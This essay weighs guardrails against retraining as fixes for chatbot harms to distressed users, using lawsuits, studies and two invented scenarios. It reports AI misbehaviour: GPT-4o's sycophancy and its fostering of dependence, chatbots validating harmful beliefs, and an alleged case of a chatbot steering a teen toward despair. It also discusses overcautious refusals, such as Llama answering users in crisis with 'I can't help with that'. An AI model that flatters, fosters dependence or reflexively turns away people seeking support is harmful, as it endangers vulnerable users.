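Williams, Zannone and Mateen, of the health nonprofit PATH, make the fullest case against bolted-on safeguards in *Alignment Plausibility* (2026). They argue that chatbot companies profit from holding users' attention, while good psychological support often requires friction, such as gently challenging a distorted belief. They accept that crisis measures have made chatbots safer, but call them "reactive solutions attached to a misaligned model", meaning a model whose training has not given it the right values.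 In their view, these fixes are fragile because the next model may go wrong in a new way and need another patch.

Williams and colleagues borrow a classification of safety arguments from AI safety research. A developer can argue that a system cannot cause harm, that external controls prevent it from causing harm, or that people can trust it to behave well even without controls. A chatbot that talks to distressed people can cause harm, and external controls miss harm that builds up over many sessions. Developers therefore need the argument from trust, which Williams and colleagues admit the field is least equipped to make.

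They propose that a developer should have to show a regulator "alignment plausibility", meaning that a product's stated values, training and oversight are together consistent with safe results. They have not tested this proposal. Since it requires oversight and covers the whole product, including guardrails, it is not a case for retraining alone.

Other critics also want several kinds of fix. In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies, such as court orders and settlements, to recommend what courts should require of social media and chatbot companies. They favor removing harmful features because this protects people who never open a settings menu, but they write that "no single category is sufficient on its own". Four of the eight authors work at Tech Justice Law, which is suing OpenAI. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot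 Harms*, from the US research institute Data & Society, likewise combines regulation of design choices with human review of serious complaints.

The mismatch between diagnosis and demands is greatest in the Raine family's lawsuit. In the complaint, filed by Edelson PC, the family calls Adam's death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices" but asks the court mainly for guardrails. One reason may be that a judge can much more easily check whether a chatbot ends a conversation than whether it has become less validating.

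| Critics | Changes they want to the model or its design | Guardrails and oversight they want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Williams and colleagues | Values drawn from clinical practice, and training that instills them | Monitoring across sessions, with a way to escalate problems |
| Chapman and colleagues | Bans on unsafe features, and a default version for minors that does not mimic a human | User and parental controls, reporting tools and an independent monitor |
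| Raine family | Fixed refusals of questions about methods, and deletion of models built on minors' conversations without safeguards | Automatic endings to conversations about methods, alerts to parents, age checks and quarterly audits |

### Where the cause lies

The Raines list five features of GPT-4o that they say fostered dependence: a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a push to keep conversations going, and round-the-clock availability. Sycophancy and the mannerisms are largely dispositions of the model. Memory and availability are product features that retraining would not change. A company could limit both without changing the model's weights, so a guardrail can remove part of what the Raines consider the cause.

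Chapman and colleagues classify some measures of this kind, including limits on a chatbot's memory, as "harm prevention". They use "harm mitigation" for tools that users operate themselves, such as time controls and reporting forms. They note that few people use such tools, but this is not evidence against a classifier that runs automatically.

There is strong evidence that a model's dispositions affect its replies. A single training update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and GPT-5.4 gave far fewer delusional replies than GPT-4o when Moore and colleagues replayed the same conversations. It is much harder to show that such replies caused a death or a psychotic episode. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* argues that the users in these lawsuits showed warning signs before they ever used a chatbot. But in one of the cases it filed in October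 2026, Tech Justice Law alleges that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, had no history of mental health problems, and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him he was destined to suffer.

The two sides also disagree about motive. The Raines allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to create dependence, while OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that "our goal isn't to hold people's attention". Motive matters less for choosing a fix than it does in court, because accidental sycophancy produces the same replies as deliberate sycophancy. Chapman and colleagues accept that training can increase sycophancy unintentionally.

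Developers can't simply train chatbots not to validate users, because distressed people often need validation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes an automated judge that scores conversations on 39 scales and treats validation as a concern only under certain conditions, such as when it endorses a harmful belief, discourages the user from seeking help or increases dependence. A chatbot that withholds validation can also do harm. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Google's Gemma validated a user's "profound pain" over a discontinued AI model, while Meta's Llama turned away users in crisis with "I can't help with that".

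### Guardrails that don't wait for a crisis

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues observe in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) that chatbots' safety measures activate most clearly when distress becomes acute. This is a fair description of crisis banners, alerts to parents and ChatGPT's safety router. But a daily time limit or a permanent crisis link doesn't depend on detecting distress, and a system prompt can affect the first reply of every chat. Anthropic's app prompt, for example, clearly improved its models' handling of conversations about suicide and self-harm.

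A guardrail could even target harm that builds gradually through repeated validation. *TherapyProbe* (2026), which used simulations to look for harmful patterns in mental health chatbots, describes how repeatedly agreeing with hopeless statements can deepen despair. It proposes that software count consecutive validating replies and, after a set number, require one that reframes the problem or suggests a way of coping. Such a counter could act even when no single message looks dangerous.

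The counter would need a classifier that recognizes validation, which is probably harder than recognizing suicidal intent. Even the model that Kim and colleagues trained for a similar task, spotting harmful counseling, performed poorly. The counter would also interrupt a bereaved person who only wanted sympathy. But that mistake would do much less harm than blocking a message, since the user would still get a reply, with a suggestion they didn't need.

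The critics are therefore right about the crisis guardrails that companies have emphasized, though not about guardrails in general.

### Harm before the first alarm

Vecchione and colleagues give the best description of what happens earlier. They interviewed 18 American adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight also kept a diary for four weeks, and some took part in focus groups or exit interviews.

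Most users had started with practical tasks, such as work assignments, and drifted into personal matters. "I don't think I actually realized it was happening", one said. Sessions recorded in the diaries lasted from 15 minutes to four hours. One man, who had built a romantic partner in ChatGPT, compared cutting back to withdrawal from an addiction. A suicide classifier would have been unlikely to flag most of this.

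Many participants had noticed the flattery and written standing instructions against it, but they still described a constant effort to stop the chatbot from agreeing with them. This is modest evidence that instructions don't restrain a model's tendencies for long, although a developer's system prompt may work better than a user's instructions.

Vecchione and colleagues had a small sample and no comparison group, so they can describe how dependence grows but not how often it ends in a crisis. OpenAI estimates that heightened attachment to ChatGPT is about as common among users as explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

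The Raine case only partly supports this part of the critics' argument. According to the family, Adam became attached to the chatbot before OpenAI's system began flagging his messages, but the flagging had allegedly begun by December 2024, about four months before he died. If so, a firm intervention that month might have helped even without a change in the model's disposition.

The Habib case, as his family's lawyers describe it, fits better. Crisis filters look for signs of danger, and a conversation about whether life is worth the suffering can look like a philosophical discussion until quite late.

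### Whether the harm remains

A guardrail leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the critics are right in a narrow sense that it doesn't change the model's disposition. But it can still prevent some of the harm. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o seemed less harmful inside the ChatGPT app than outside it, though replacing it with GPT-5 made a much larger difference.

The complaint that patches are fragile also applies to retraining. OpenAI's self-harm scores, for example, have gone down as well as up between versions.

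Williams and colleagues also worry about training in which the AI model that grades replies has the same bad habits as the model being trained. This is one reason they want outside oversight.

### The developers' case for layers

OpenAI described ChatGPT's protections in August 2025 as a "stack of layered safeguards" and called its approach defense in depth. Anthropic says it uses "a combination of model training and product interventions". Both companies count training as a layer, so neither relies on guardrails alone. They and the critics disagree about which layer deserves the most effort and whether the layers cover harms that develop slowly as well as sudden ones.

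The developers argue that every method, including retraining and classifiers, fails some of the time. A second safeguard can catch some of what the first misses, but when both tend to miss the same cases, it helps less than their individual failure rates imply.

Guardrails are also quick to change. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt the same night it recognized the sycophancy problem, while its October 2025 retraining took months. A company that has just learned of a dangerous pattern needs something it can change immediately, and critics who want better training have no substitute for guardrails while retraining is under way.

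Roughly 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If it responded badly to only 1% of them, that would be 12,000 people. A classifier that caught half of the bad replies and replaced them with good ones would protect 6,000 people a week. Better training might do the same, but no company has reduced its failure rate to zero, so a second check would still have failures to catch.

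This reasoning works best when particular bad replies cause the harm. If someone becomes dependent over several months, the harm may be spread across thousands of friendly replies, each of which a reviewer would approve. A second check then has almost nothing to catch, and the user's protection depends mostly on the model's disposition and on crude limits such as time caps. OpenAI seemed to recognize the need to act sooner when it wrote in August 2025 that it was exploring how to connect people with licensed therapists before an acute crisis, though it would still need a way to identify who needed a therapist.

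### Do guardrails reduce the pressure to retrain?

Vecchione and colleagues argue that companies treat chatbot safety as a form of compliance, applying it when they face legal or reputational risk. If they are right, a visible guardrail could satisfy regulators and journalists and leave companies less reason to do the slower work on the model. *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raised a related worry, calling ChatGPT's parental controls a welcome start that "cannot be the endpoint".

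The record of 2025 and 2026 contradicts the strong version of this claim, that guardrails replace retraining. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Within weeks of starting to test its safety router, the company had retrained its default model and stopped sending distressed users to its reasoning models, even though those models still scored better on self-harm. In that case retraining weakened a guardrail, the reverse of what the critics predict.

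Techdirt also argues that the companies would not have improved their models this much if they were indifferent to safety. This is reasonable, but the companies made these improvements while facing lawsuits and hostile press coverage. The improvements are therefore weak evidence of what a company would have done if its guardrails had satisfied everyone.

Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 is better evidence for the critics, because the app's system prompt allowed the company to postpone retraining the model to improve its answers about suicide and self-harm. Businesses that build on Fable 5 don't get the prompt automatically, so their users may still receive the worse answers. But the developers recommend postponing retraining when a problem needs an immediate fix, so the length of the delay matters most.

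Customers may have slowed changes to chatbots' dispositions more than guardrails have. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights links the August 2025 backlash that brought back GPT-4o to GPT-5's more muted tone. It notes that friendliness drives engagement and revenue, so a company that makes its chatbot less agreeable may lose money.

Chapman and colleagues want courts to stop companies from tying bonuses and product goals to measures associated with harm, such as overnight use. They cite as precedent opioid settlements in which drug companies agreed to end pay incentives for increasing sales volume. They acknowledge that such terms are uncommon in publicly available settlements with technology companies, and the idea is untested for chatbots. But it would apply to both guardrails and training, since the same managers decide on both.

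### The risk of too much caution

A third group worries more about how cautious chatbots will become than about which fix companies choose. Miers and Yeh point to a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. In another study, 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those found the advice helpful. Techdirt quotes someone who credits ChatGPT with saving their life because they could say they were suicidal without anyone calling the police.

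Guardrails can drive such people away by reflexively referring them elsewhere or suddenly ending the conversation. Retraining can also drive them away if the model learns to push back as much as Haiku 4.5 sometimes did. If a company responds to lawsuits by making both the classifier and the training stricter, these users can't get support from any part of the product.

The evidence that chatbots help has serious weaknesses. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so a sycophantic chatbot could score well on helpfulness while making someone worse off, and surveys of users cannot include those who died. Benefit and harm can also come from the same conversations. Participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study valued a listener that was always available and never judged them, but some blamed those same qualities for their dependence. Several had stopped therapy or could not afford it,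 so taking the chatbot away would not have gotten them therapy.

Techdirt's preferred example is Nomi, a companion app whose chatbot stays in character even in sensitive conversations. Nomi's representative, Alex Cardinell, says the chatbot refers users to crisis services when needed, and argues that they are more likely to accept help from a character they trust. In effect, Nomi relies on the chatbot's disposition instead of guardrails, which partly matches the critics' position, although Techdirt opposes the liability that many critics want. But if the character's judgment is poor, the user's trust makes its mistakes more dangerous, and Techdirt offers only users' accounts as evidence that Nomi's judgment is good.

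### Two invented cases

Suppose a man is using a chatbot to rewrite his résumé and suddenly writes that he intends to kill himself tonight. He has no long relationship with the chatbot, so a guardrail can't have missed earlier harm from one. Classifiers work best on explicit statements, and recent models respond appropriately to nearly all single messages like this.

In an example with invented numbers, the model responds badly to 20 of every 1,000 people like him, and the classifier misses 50. If their failures were independent, about one person in 1,000 would get both a bad reply and no alarm. With a correlation of 0.25, about nine would. Either is clearly better than 20, provided that the alarm leads to something useful. A banner above a reply that encourages him would count as a success here, but it might do him little good.

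The guardrail mostly helps with the first exchange. If he answers that he has already called the crisis line and doesn't want to call again, the banner offers nothing more. He then needs a model that asks whether he is safe, keeps talking and doesn't start agreeing with him. Miers and Yeh would worry about a product that ended the conversation here, while the Raines would worry about one that continued it whatever he said.

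Suppose a woman moves to a new city and uses a chatbot to plan meals. In the second month she complains to it about a colleague. By the sixth month she talks to it for three hours a night, asks it to settle every disagreement with her sister and has stopped answering two old friends, though she has never mentioned despair or death.

A crisis classifier has nothing to detect, so it does not trigger the banner, the router or the alert to a trusted contact. OpenAI's safety summaries would not help either, because they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A break reminder might appear, but she could dismiss it with one click. Software could track her hours without reading her messages, but a programmer who works with the chatbot all day would log the same hours. The critics are mostly right in this case, since the guardrails now in use would barely change her situation.

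A retrained model could act in every conversation without first detecting that she was in trouble. It could let her say goodnight instead of asking another question, ask what her sister might think, and encourage her to call one of the friends. OpenAI's scores for emotional reliance rose sharply after its October 2025 retraining, so developers can evidently train such replies.

Each of a user's conversations might look healthy while the pattern over six months did not, and a model with access only to the current chat can't detect that she has stopped seeing her friends. Detecting this would require the monitoring across sessions that Williams and colleagues call for, which raises a privacy problem. She might also find the new model cold and switch to another company's chatbot.

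If she became suicidal in the seventh month and said so, the crisis classifier would probably detect it, and the banner would give her a stranger's phone number. But she would have spent half a year learning to bring every problem to the chatbot, so whether she called might depend heavily on what the chatbot wrote below the banner.
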